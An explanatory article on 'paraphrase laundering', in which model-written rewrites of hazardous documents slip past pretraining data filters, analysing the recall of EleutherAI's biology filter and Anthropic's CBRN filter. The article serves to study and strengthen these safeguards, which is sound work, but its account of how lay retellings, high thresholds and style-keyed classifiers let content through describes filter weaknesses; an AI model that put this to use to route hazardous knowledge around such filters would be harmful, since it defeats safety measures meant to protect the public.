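# Model-written rewrites of filtered hazardous documents in pretraining data

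## How a removed document can return in other words

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next word across billions of documents or more. Most of that text comes from the public web, and a small part of the web holds technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Some developers therefore use a hazard filter to remove documents containing such knowledge from the training corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes a working filter for biology from the research group EleutherAI, and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes one for weapons knowledge from the AI company Anthropic.

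A hazard filter deletes only one developer's copy of a document. The document stays online, where other developers can train models on it, and those models can then restate its content in new words. Such a restatement is a rewrite, and the original text is its source document. Paraphrase laundering happens when rewrites bring a removed document's content back into a corpus, whether or not anyone intends it.

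### The route

1. A developer runs a hazard filter over a corpus and removes a document.
2. Another developer, with a weaker filter or none, trains a model on a corpus that still contains the document.
3. Someone asks that model about the subject, and the model's answer restates part of the document in new words.
4. That person, or an automated publishing system, posts the answer on a public page.
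5. A web crawler copies the page into an archive such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit collection that many developers draw on for training text.
6. The first developer builds its next corpus from the archive, and the filter scores the page as a new document. Nothing in the page links it to the one that the developer removed.

The second step is plausible but hard to measure. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien wrote that he had not seen much about data filtering from open-source developers. Some frontier developers do mention it, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details of what they had removed. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models have trained on a given hazardous text.

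A removed document's content does not always return this way. The model may refuse the question or garble the answer, and Common Crawl collects only publicly accessible pages, so its archive won't include an answer behind a login.

A removed document can also return by shorter routes. A user can paste a paper into a chatbot and ask for a summary, even if the model never trained on the paper. Developers also rewrite web pages themselves to get better training text, so a rewrite can enter the training data without being posted online and crawled. The order of filtering and rewriting then matters, because a filter run before the rewriting scores the source document, while one run afterwards scores only the rewrite.

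### What a filter can look at

The filtering tool that takes the least compute is a blocklist, which removes documents containing listed terms or sends them for review. It matches exact strings, so it can still catch a rewrite that keeps the technical terms, but not one that replaces them with everyday words.

A classifier is a model that scores each document for hazard, often between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. The classifier learns whatever features separate the hazardous examples from the harmless ones in its training data. These may be the subject matter, but they may also be vocabulary, sentence style or the look of a scientific paper. A rewrite can keep the subject matter and change all the others. How much this weakens detection depends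 on the classifier's design. Some simple classifiers count single words and word pairs, so they depend heavily on wording, whereas a classifier built on a language model can process whole passages.

The remaining tool is matching, which compares each new document with documents the developer already knows to be hazardous. N-gram overlap matches documents by their shared runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). It relies on word order, which nearly any rewrite changes.

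Matching by meaning uses embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Since a rewrite keeps the content of its source document, their embeddings should be close, so cosine similarity seems like a natural way to detect paraphrase laundering.

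Deciding whether two texts are close still requires a similarity cut-off, and practice varies. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) used 0.95 when checking model-written patent texts for overlap with test documents, which removed between 0.3% and 0.8% of each model's output. Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, used 0.85 to merge near-identical survey features. Neither number carries over to hazard filtering, because different embedding models give the same pair of texts different scores.

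Four measures describe how well a filter works. For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 documents, 100 of them hazardous, and a filter might flag 150, of which 90 are hazardous.

- Recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, is 90 / 100, or 90%.
- Precision, the share of flagged documents that are in fact hazardous, is 90 / 150, or 60%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 0.72.
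- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags, is 60 / 900, or about 7%.

Recall is the most important measure of how well a filter handles rewrites, but overall recall can hide how many rewrites it misses. Suppose 20 of the 100 hazardous documents are rewrites, and the filter catches 78 of the 80 originals but only 12 of the 20 rewrites. Overall recall is 90%, but recall on rewrites is 60%. A test set without rewrites would not show this gap.

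The number of rewrites also matters. If a crawl picks up k rewrites of the same document and the filter's recall on rewrites is r, the filter misses k × (1 − r) of them on average. With 25 rewrites, that is ten at 60% recall and 2.5 at 90%, so a filter that misses only a small share of rewrites can still let a removed document's content back in.

### A paragraph about bread

A harmless text can stand in for a hazardous one. Here is a short paragraph on how yeast raises bread:

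> Baker's yeast feeds on the sugars in dough. Enzymes called amylases break the starch in flour into maltose, and the yeast ferments the maltose into carbon dioxide and ethanol. The gas collects in small bubbles. A network of gluten stretches around the bubbles and holds them, so the dough rises. At 27 degrees Celsius the dough doubles in about an hour.

A close rewrite keeps the technical terms:

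> Dough rises through fermentation. Amylases in the flour first turn starch into maltose. Baker's yeast then consumes this sugar and gives off ethanol and carbon dioxide. Strands of gluten trap the gas as bubbles, and at 27 degrees Celsius the loaf reaches twice its size in roughly sixty minutes.

A lay retelling drops them:

> Bread puffs up because tiny living things in the mix eat something sweet and breathe out gas. Wet flour is elastic, so it holds the gas in, a bit like a balloon, and the lump slowly swells. It will soon be much bigger if it is left somewhere warm.

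A toy blocklist has six terms (yeast, amylases, maltose, carbon dioxide, ethanol, gluten), and the filter flags any text containing at least two of them. The word runs in the table ignore punctuation and capital letters.

| Text | Words | Blocklist terms present | Three-word runs shared with the original | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61 | 6 of 6 | n/a | n/a |
| Close rewrite | 49 | 6 of 6 | 3 | 5 words |
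| Lay retelling | 51 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 2 words |

The blocklist flags the close rewrite as readily as the original but misses the lay retelling. Matching runs of words against the original works badly on both. The longest run left in the close rewrite is five words, "at 27 degrees Celsius the", and it remains only because a temperature is awkward to paraphrase. A filter that looked for shared runs of 13 words, a common choice, would find nothing in either text.

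Real corpora show the same pattern. *MiST* (2026), which trains language models for cybersecurity, used 13-word runs to find training samples that overlapped with test questions. The full check removed about 3.78% of the samples. Most of these came from model-written text based on public catalogues of software flaws and attack methods. Those samples and the test questions cite the same identifiers, which, like temperatures, tend to stay unchanged when text is rewritten.

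Madler gives a better idea of how rare such matches are in ordinary prose. He took 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT, wrote a brief for each and had five models write a new post from the brief. Only 0.19% of the pairs of original and new posts shared a run of 13 words. The models worked only from the briefs, so the new posts are probably less similar to the originals than direct rewrites would be, but a filter that looks for long shared runs of words would have caught almost none of them.

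A hand count cannot show how a classifier or an embedding would score the bread paragraphs. The close rewrite would probably score near the original and the lay retelling further off, but how far off depends on the model.

### Three changes under one word

The bread texts differ in more than vocabulary, and "rewrite" loosely covers changes that have different consequences for safety.

The close rewrite changes the sentences but keeps the facts about the enzymes, sugar, temperature and time. If the subject were dangerous, failing to filter out the rewrite would be about as bad as failing to filter out the original.

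A new-format rewrite turns one kind of document into another, such as a paper into a lecture or an exam. The exam question "Which sugar do amylases release from the starch in flour?" tests a fact from the original paragraph, but it contains only one blocklist term, so it would pass the toy filter. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might also miss it.

Loss of detail removes some of the content. The lay retelling gives no enzyme, named sugar, temperature or time, so nobody could use it to set up a bakery. Strictly, it is only a partial rewrite, and a filter that misses it lets through rather little. Studies of rewriting often mix the three, although a low recall figure is much more worrying when the missed texts kept their detail.

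### Who makes rewrites, and how many

Most rewriting is done for reasons unrelated to filters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes models that rephrase web pages as clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers, to get more value out of the same training data. The training text in *MiST* includes paraphrases, educational rewrites and dialogues. Companies publish model-written posts because they cost little and may bring in visitors from search engines. People also ask chatbots to explain things, and some of the answers end up on web pages.

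Paraphrase laundering can happen without intent. Rewriting can also be deliberate, but the documented concern there is copyright. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, describe "data laundering", in which a provider rewrites protected text, trains on the rewrites and can then claim that it never used the originals. They trained a Llama-2 model on restyled Wikipedia articles, then tried to show that it had learned from the original articles by querying it with them. The score on one standard test fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.539, where 0.5 is chance.

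The most useful recent figure for the volume of new AI-written text comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), for which Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran an AI-text detector over English-language pages from Common Crawl. In the July 2026 crawl, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing or editing. Pew Research Center cautions in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that those pages are not a random sample of the web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the firm Graphite, about half of new English-language articles since early 2025, but Graphite counted only articles and listicles.

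The share of AI text among all pages, old and new, is lower and less certain. Bestvater and colleagues found 10% for English pages in July 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated about 24% for pages in all languages a month later. Their estimate may be higher because they corrected for detector errors, including missed AI pages, and excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text. Language can't explain the gap, since they found more AI text in English than in other languages.

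A developer could not entirely avoid the problem by crawling only reputable sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, compared with 27.5% in the least connected. However, these surveys measure all kinds of model-written text, and the share that restates hazardous documents is unknown.

### No test of the whole route

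No published experiment appears to have followed a document through all six steps: removal, rewriting, posting on a public page, crawling, a second round of filtering, and the training of a new model. The existing evidence covers separate parts of this sequence.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) is the closest study of transfer from one model to another. It fine-tuned "teacher" models on benchmark questions, then trained "student" models on unrelated text that the teachers had generated. Every student's score rose on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even when the student had trained only on sequences of numbers. This isn't quite the same as rewording a removed document, because number sequences don't restate anything a hazard filter could look for. Some of the gain may reflect skill at answering test questions rather than knowledge of science. The text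 also went directly from teacher to student, without being published on the web or filtered.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text in place of hazardous text. They measured how much of it a model needed to regain the knowledge that filtering had removed from its pretraining corpus. When they also suppressed that knowledge during pretraining, a model with one billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. They supplied this text deliberately, through fine-tuning, so the result does not show how much a model would learn from stray rewrites in its pretraining corpus.

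## EleutherAI's biology filter, tested on rewritten papers

O'Brien and colleagues built their biology filter to test whether leaving a subject out of a model's training corpus keeps the model from learning it. They weren't studying paraphrase laundering, but they trained and tested the filter partly on papers that a language model had rewritten. Based on their published figures, the filter's first stage probably misses under 3% of them, although these rewrites were likely easy to catch.

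The filter targets proxy knowledge, meaning less dangerous knowledge close to a hazard, which researchers study in place of the hazard itself. The labelled examples come from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science with matching collections of documents. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 24,453 papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues explain in a blog post about the project that using a proxy let them be fairly open about their data and results.

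### A blocklist, then a classifier

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues built it by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers. They then ran the model over the terms again to confirm that each one, taken alone, was related to biological risk.

Proxy papers also had to account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences in the labelled papers, so a term found in 40 proxy papers and 60 general ones would just pass. As a result, the list includes many everyday laboratory terms. A random sample of 100 terms contains "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that biologists use as a glowing marker.

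A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. If it has two or more, the filter either removes it or sends it to the second stage, a classifier. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to labelling text rather than writing it. It processes long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

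O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two phases and could set the filter separately for each. The first, pretraining proper, used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a large collection of English web pages. The second, annealing, used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked questions.

| Setting | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
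| Strong filter: blocklist alone in both phases | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak filter: blocklist alone in pretraining, both stages in annealing (threshold 0.0105) | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak filter: both stages in both phases (threshold 0.5) | 0.94% | 2.02% |

A threshold of 0.0105 is so low that the filter removes documents with even a slight resemblance to the proxy papers. At 0.5, it removes a document only if the classifier rates it more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge.

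The order of the stages matters for rewrites. The classifier scores only the documents that the blocklist sends on, so the recall of the whole filter is a product:

recall of the filter = recall of the blocklist × recall of the classifier on what the blocklist sends on

If the blocklist catches 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier confirms 95% of those, the filter catches about 93% overall. The classifier is meant to raise precision, and adding it can only lower recall. A rewrite with fewer than two listed terms never reaches the classifier, so it passes the filter however well the classifier handles meaning.

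### Three rewrites of every paper

The WMDP documents are almost all scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained only on them would do badly on lecture transcripts, news articles and exams. So they had a Llama model rewrite every proxy paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the general biology papers.

To widen the training data further, they added texts on unrelated subjects, including economics and law, as examples of documents to keep. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 DCLM pages that the blocklist had flagged.

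It is not entirely clear which model wrote the rewrites. O'Brien and colleagues name Llama 3.1 8B where they describe the data, but Llama 3.3 70B where they print the prompts, in their compute estimate, and in their blog post. A smaller model would be more likely to drop or garble details, so the choice could affect how closely the rewrites follow the papers.

All versions of a paper went into the same split (training, validation or test). Otherwise, the classifier might have been trained on a lecture about a paper and tested on an exam about the same paper. It could then have done well by recognising that paper's particular subject, and the test would have overstated its recall on rewrites of unfamiliar papers.

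This makes the test harder in one respect than catching paraphrase laundering. A developer who has removed a document can still add its terms to the blocklist or use it to train the classifier. The test measures how well the filter catches rewrites of papers that were not used to build it, so recall on rewrites of known papers could well be higher.

### Recall on the rewrites

O'Brien and colleagues give a single recall figure for the blocklist, without separating originals from rewrites. Their counts still limit how badly it can have done on the rewrites. These are the documents they set aside for testing:

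| | Original documents | Rewrites | Web pages labelled by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proxy knowledge | 2,444 | 7,338 | 1,027 |
| Without proxy knowledge | 7,483 | 5,401 | 6,637 |

They report results for two test sets, one based only on WMDP and one that also includes the web pages. They do not say outright that the WMDP-only set includes the rewrites, so the following estimate is an inference.

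1. If it does, the set has 2,444 + 7,338 = 9,782 proxy documents, and 75% of them are rewrites.
2. The blocklist's recall on this set is 98.02%, so it misses 1.98% of 9,782, or about 194 documents.
3. In the worst case for rewrites, all 194 are rewrites. Recall on rewrites is then 1 − 194 / 7,338, or about 97.4%.

If the misses are spread evenly, recall is 98% on both kinds of document. If all the misses are originals, recall is 100% on rewrites and about 92% on originals.

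The published precision and accuracy offer a way to check the inference. The blocklist correctly flags about 9,588 of the proxy documents. Its precision is 58.28%, so it must flag about 16,452 documents in all, of which 6,864 are false alarms. That leaves 6,020 of the 12,884 harmless documents that it correctly lets through. Accuracy, the share of all documents that a filter sorts correctly, should therefore be:

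(9,588 + 6,020) / 22,666 = 68.9%

O'Brien and colleagues report 68.75%. A test set with only the original documents would give about 82%, so theirs almost certainly includes the rewrites. The published figures aren't enough to explain the small remaining gap of about 25 documents.

Recall is slightly higher on the larger test set, at 98.21%, because the added pages all came from documents that the blocklist had already flagged. It could not miss any of them, and the number of misses again works out to about 194. The higher recall is therefore not evidence that the blocklist does better on real web pages.

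Recall may differ by format, but it can't be below about 92% for any of them. Exams make up about a third of the rewrites (2,446 documents), and if every miss were an exam, recall on exams would still be about 92%. The same limit applies to lectures and articles.

If a crawl picked up 25 rewrites of one paper, the blocklist, with its recall of 97.4%, would miss 0.7 of them on average. That average could be misleading, because the misses may be concentrated in a few papers. If a paper uses few of the listed terms, all its rewrites may use few of them too. The 194 misses could be single versions of 194 papers, or all four versions of about 49. In the second case, the blocklist would catch every version of nearly all the papers and miss every version of a few.

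### Easy rewrites

The 97% recall is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch rewrites that differ from those tested, and there are several reasons to expect lower recall on them.

Vocabulary matters most. O'Brien and colleagues told the model to keep all technical terms and numbers in the articles and lectures. They gave no such instruction for the exams, but the exams were meant to test technical knowledge specific to each paper, which is hard to do without technical terms. All of these rewrites change the format but keep most of the detail, like the exam question about amylases, and none is a lay retelling like the one about bread puffing up. The high recall therefore mostly confirms that a blocklist catches rewrites that keep its terms.

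The rewrites were meant to make the filter's training data more varied, not to get past the list, so the result applies better to accidental laundering than to deliberate laundering. Even for accidental laundering, real chatbot answers vary more than the output of three fixed prompts. The rewrites and all the classifier's training text were in English, so the test doesn't cover translations.

Length could matter as well. A rewrite of a whole paper has many chances to include two listed terms, while a chatbot's answer about one point in the paper has fewer. As a rough illustration, suppose listed terms are scattered at random and a document contains m of them on average. The chance that it contains fewer than two is:

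e^(−m) × (1 + m)

For m = 5.5 this is 2.7%, close to the worst-case miss rate above. For a text half as long, with m = 2.75, it is 24%. Real terms are not scattered at random. Most biology papers probably contain far more than five or six of them, and the misses probably come from a few unusual papers. If so, shortening the text would raise the miss rate less, but the published recall still applies to long documents.

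O'Brien and colleagues chose the blocklist's 40% ratio by trying different values on a validation set where about two thirds of the proxy documents were rewrites made in the same way. This helped the blocklist somewhat, but it probably didn't inflate the result much, since they were tuning one number on thousands of documents.

A discrepancy about the source of the terms is more worrying. The appendix gives it as the 15,231 training papers, but the main text gives it as all 24,453 proxy papers. If the main text is right, the list includes terms from the test papers, and recall on unfamiliar papers would be lower than 98%. The appendix is more detailed, so it is more likely to be correct.

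### What the high recall costs

The blocklist catches nearly all the rewrites partly because it also flags many harmless documents. In the WMDP-only test set, it flags 6,864 of the 12,884 harmless documents, a false-positive rate of about 53%. Most of those harmless documents are about biology, so the rate on ordinary web pages is far lower. The blocklist flagged only 8.42% of DCLM.

The filter's precision is lower on web pages than in the test. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74,865 flagged pages and found proxy knowledge in only 8,538 of them, about 11%. The true share may be lower, because O'Brien and colleagues told the model to count borderline cases as proxy knowledge. If the sample is typical, the strong filter removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents, of which Llama would have labelled only 3.9 million as containing proxy knowledge.

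The classifier removes many of these false alarms. A classifier that agreed with Llama's labels would remove slightly under 1% of the corpus (11% of 8.42%), and the extra weak filter removed 0.94%. At the lower threshold, both stages still flag some harmless documents. Random samples of the documents the weak filter removed from the annealing data include a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an article about a cancelled college basketball tournament.

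Despite such mistakes, filtering only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by how little the removals hurt, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. If they are right, a developer can use a broad blocklist, the kind most likely to catch rewrites, without hurting the model much. But they tested fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters. A company whose customers use its model for biology might also be less willing to lose millions of harmless papers and articles.

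The documents the blocklist lets through are a bigger gap in the evidence. Llama labelled only pages the blocklist had flagged, and nobody labelled a sample from the other 91.58% of DCLM, about 375 million documents. If one in a thousand of those contained proxy knowledge, the blocklist would have missed 375,000 documents, and its recall on the real corpus would be about 91% instead of 98%. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the filter's performance on the actual training data, because labelling so much text would have been too difficult.

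### No recall figure for the classifier

The classifier is the part of the filter that might recognise a rewrite by its meaning, but O'Brien and colleagues report no recall for it, either overall or on rewrites. The version of the paper they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same single row of results for the blocklist. The blog post has no recall figures.

How EleutherAI chose the threshold is little help in estimating the filter's recall. It settled on 0.0105 and reports that this removed about 5% of the annealing data, but doesn't give the share of proxy documents caught. Recall should be high at a threshold that low, but the exact figure is unknown, and recall at 0.5 must be the same or lower.

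The training data raises another doubt about how the classifier would handle rewrites by other models. Proxy papers make up about a fifth of the original documents in the training set, but 71% of the rewrites. The classifier, unlike the blocklist, could therefore learn to treat the style of a Llama rewrite as a sign of hazard. That would raise its recall on the test rewrites without making it better at recognising hazardous content in another model's prose. It would also cause more false alarms on harmless lectures and exams.

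O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on data that went through both stages in both phases, with the classifier threshold at 0.0105. It scored about the same on WMDP-Bio questions as the strong-filter model, whose data had gone through the blocklist alone. This is indirect evidence that the classifier wasn't returning many hazardous documents to the corpus, since the model should have learned something from them. The comparison covers originals and rewrites together, so it can't show whether the classifier handles the two equally well.

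There is no such evidence for the higher threshold. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the model card for the unfiltered baseline, covers a suite of 18 models. One of them was trained with the extra weak filter, but the paper's table of benchmark results for filtered models omits it. The filtering code is public and researchers can apply for access to the WMDP papers, so an outside group could rebuild the classifier and measure its recall on originals and rewrites separately.

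### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio to see whether the filter had kept proxy knowledge out of them. The full question set is a poor measure because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing gets 25%. They therefore showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and removed the 405 questions that all three still got right. The remaining 868 are the robust questions.

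They also used a cloze test. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice. The model couldn't compare the options in this test.

| Model's training data | Robust questions | Cloze test |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 33.9% | 26.8% |

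Random guessing scores 25% on both tests. The filtered models score close to that on the cloze test. On the robust questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The two filters' scores are too close to rank, because with only 868 questions the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on nearly 99,000 such questions. Both improved by about two points on the robust questions and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model seems to know less. The filtered models also still did worse than the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on the proxy papers.

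O'Brien and colleagues argue that the drop to near-random scores suggests their filters have high enough recall. That inference is reasonable for the documents that were common in their corpus, most of which were presumably ordinary papers and web pages. The scores are weak evidence about rewrites, because the researchers did not add any to the models' pretraining data and nobody counted how many were already there. If rewrites were rare in DCLM, a filter that missed every one could have produced almost the same scores.

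The remaining lead on the robust questions is just as hard to interpret. It may come from proxy documents that the filter missed. But a model can also use general biology to rule out wrong answers, and it may still be able to guess some answers from the wording of the questions. The near-random cloze scores support the last two explanations, because the cloze test gives a model no options to compare.

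## Anthropic's weapons filter, tested on model-written text

Chen and colleagues, who built Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge, had no labelled documents, while EleutherAI could test its filter on thousands of labelled papers. Chen's team therefore compared classifiers using only text that a language model had written. The classifier that scored best on this text made the filter worse when they used it on a real corpus. They did not test rewrites of particular documents, but their results suggest that a classifier's score on model-written text can be a poor predictor of how it will handle human writing.

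### Five kinds of scorer

The filter targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so it covers more subjects than EleutherAI's. Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of scorer for it but did not test any of them on rewrites, so the last column of this table is inferred from how each scorer works.

| Scorer | How it rates a document | What it mainly reads | Likely effect of a rewrite |
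|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity matching | Density of names from a list of harmful CBRN entities | Terms | Small if the names stay, large if they go |
| FastText | Learned weights for words and word pairs | Wording | Moderate for a close rewrite, large for a lay retelling |
| Holdout loss | Difference in how well two language models predict the text | Wording and some meaning | Hard to predict |
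| Fine-tuned classifier | Judgement of a small language model trained on labelled examples | Meaning and some style | Small if it learned from similar prose |
| Prompted classifier | Judgement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules | Meaning | Probably the smallest |

Named-entity matching depends on a document's length as well as its terms. The earlier bread paragraph mentions the toy blocklist's terms eight times in 61 words, or 13 times per 100 words. The close rewrite mentions them six times in 49 words, or 12 per 100. If a baker put that rewrite in a 500-word post about a day at work, the density would fall to about one per 100. EleutherAI's blocklist counts distinct terms, so the post would still reach its limit of two, but a density rule might let it through.

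FastText would recognise some of the close rewrite, which keeps the pairs "baker's yeast" and "carbon dioxide" but loses most of the others.

Holdout loss needs two language models. One is an ordinary base model. The other is a "canary" that Chen and colleagues either trained on harmful documents or prompted with some as examples. Both models predict the document token by token, and the score is the difference in their average error, or loss:

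score = loss of the base model − loss of the canary

The canary should predict harmful CBRN text better than the other model does, which gives such text a high score. In a made-up example, a technical paper might produce a loss of 2.9 on the other model and 2.3 on the canary, a gap of 0.6. Language models tend to predict model-written prose well, so a rewrite of the paper might produce losses of 2.1 and 1.8, a gap of only 0.3, even if it kept every fact.

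The remaining two scorers are language models that process whole passages, so both should recognise a close rewrite. The fine-tuned classifier may also have learned the style of its training examples, as EleutherAI's may have. The prompted classifier had no such training, and its scores depend on how well the written rules define harm.

Cost is a problem for a developer who wants to catch rewrites. The two cheapest scorers, named-entity matching and FastText, depend most on terms and wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus.

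### Claude's answers as test documents

Chen and colleagues made their own labelled documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

The prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. This comparison excludes named-entity matching because that method's list covers only some kinds of harm.

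An F1 score sets a lower limit on recall, because for a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect:

lowest possible recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

The prompted classifier therefore caught at least about 92% of the harmful answers (0.96 / 1.04), and the fine-tuned one caught at least about 89% (0.94 / 1.06).

That is mildly encouraging, because paraphrase laundering also involves a model's answers to questions about dangerous subjects.

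But the test was probably easy. Answers to WMDP questions address hazardous subjects directly, while answers to MMLU questions are usually unrelated to them, so the set had few borderline cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the documents that it later judged as the prompted classifier, and its own prose may be easier for it to judge than prose by other writers. The set had no human-written documents, so it can't show whether either classifier handles model prose better or worse than human prose.

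### The best classifier made the filter worse

For the real corpus, Chen and colleagues scored every document with the fine-tuned classifier and tried two additions. One was named-entity matching, which ran in parallel and could flag documents by itself. The other was the prompted classifier, which ran as a second step. They then pretrained models from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data.

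Named-entity matching made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents with listed names. Adding the prompted classifier removed the benefit of filtering. Models trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

A second step usually clears documents that the first step flagged by mistake. If this one worked that way, it must have cleared many hazardous documents too. That would explain why the benefit disappeared, but not why the score rose slightly above the unfiltered model's, which may be noise.

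Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in their test. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned classifier can learn the finer distinctions from examples. Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It flagged some harmless discussions of current events, and the company concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data doesn't capture well.

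The mix of documents may also matter. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half hazardous, its precision is 95% and its F1 is 0.95. In a corpus of a million documents where one in a thousand is hazardous, it flags 950 hazardous documents and 49,950 harmless ones, so its precision is under 2%. A developer can raise the threshold to avoid this, but the result then depends on how the classifier ranks the highest-scoring documents. A difference between scores of 0.94 and 0.96 on an easy test is very weak evidence of how well it ranks them.

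### Model prose and human pages

The reversal shows that a filter that does well on model prose may misjudge human pages. The opposite error is also plausible, and it matters more for paraphrase laundering. A filter tuned on human-written papers may miss the same content in model prose. Chen and colleagues have no evidence on this. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist probably caught over 97% of rewritten papers, but those rewrites mostly kept the technical terms.

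A high threshold could make this worse, and Chen and colleagues report their main results at 0.939. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a source document might score 0.95 and its rewrite 0.92. The filter would then keep the rewrite, even though the classifier still rated it as very likely harmful. At a threshold as low as EleutherAI's 0.0105, the filter would remove both.

Anthropic's researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of CBRN information they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of good precision on real pages, but not of good recall.

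A direct test would be simple. A developer could label a set of human-written pages, have several models rewrite each one, check that the rewrites kept the hazardous detail, and run the filter on both versions at the same threshold. Any difference in recall would come from the rewriting.

### A cut of one third

For the main result, Chen and colleagues used only the fine-tuned classifier. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that it had as many documents as the unfiltered one. The filtered model's worse performance was therefore not due to having fewer training documents.

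At what they call a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the relevant comparison is how far each model is above that:

1. The unfiltered model is 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
2. The filtered model is 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
3. The relative cut is (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7, or 33%.

Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the relative reduction has a standard error of five to six percentage points. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on the tests of harmless abilities, although the mathematics results were noisy.

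Two thirds of the model's lead over chance remained after filtering. As with EleutherAI's filtered models, it is unclear how much of this came from documents that the filter missed. The result also comes from a single model size, and filtering may have a larger effect in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text token by token instead of by whole document, and the effect grew with model size. With filtering, models with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much compute to reach a given level of medical knowledge.

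### What developers disclose

Anthropic has continued to remove data for safety reasons. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "deliberate removal of some training data" had somewhat hampered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, but that a sophisticated attacker with access to the model's weights could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning. The report does not describe the filter or give the amount of data removed.

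The descriptions of newer models are vaguer. For Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) writes on its Transparency Hub that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". The classifiers could be for detecting hazardous content or, just as plausibly, spam.

OpenAI has been more specific about its older models. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI listed CBRN among the subjects it filtered out with safety classifiers, and cautioned that filtering pretraining data can't deal with harms that depend on context. A year later, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) said that OpenAI had reused these filters for two open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

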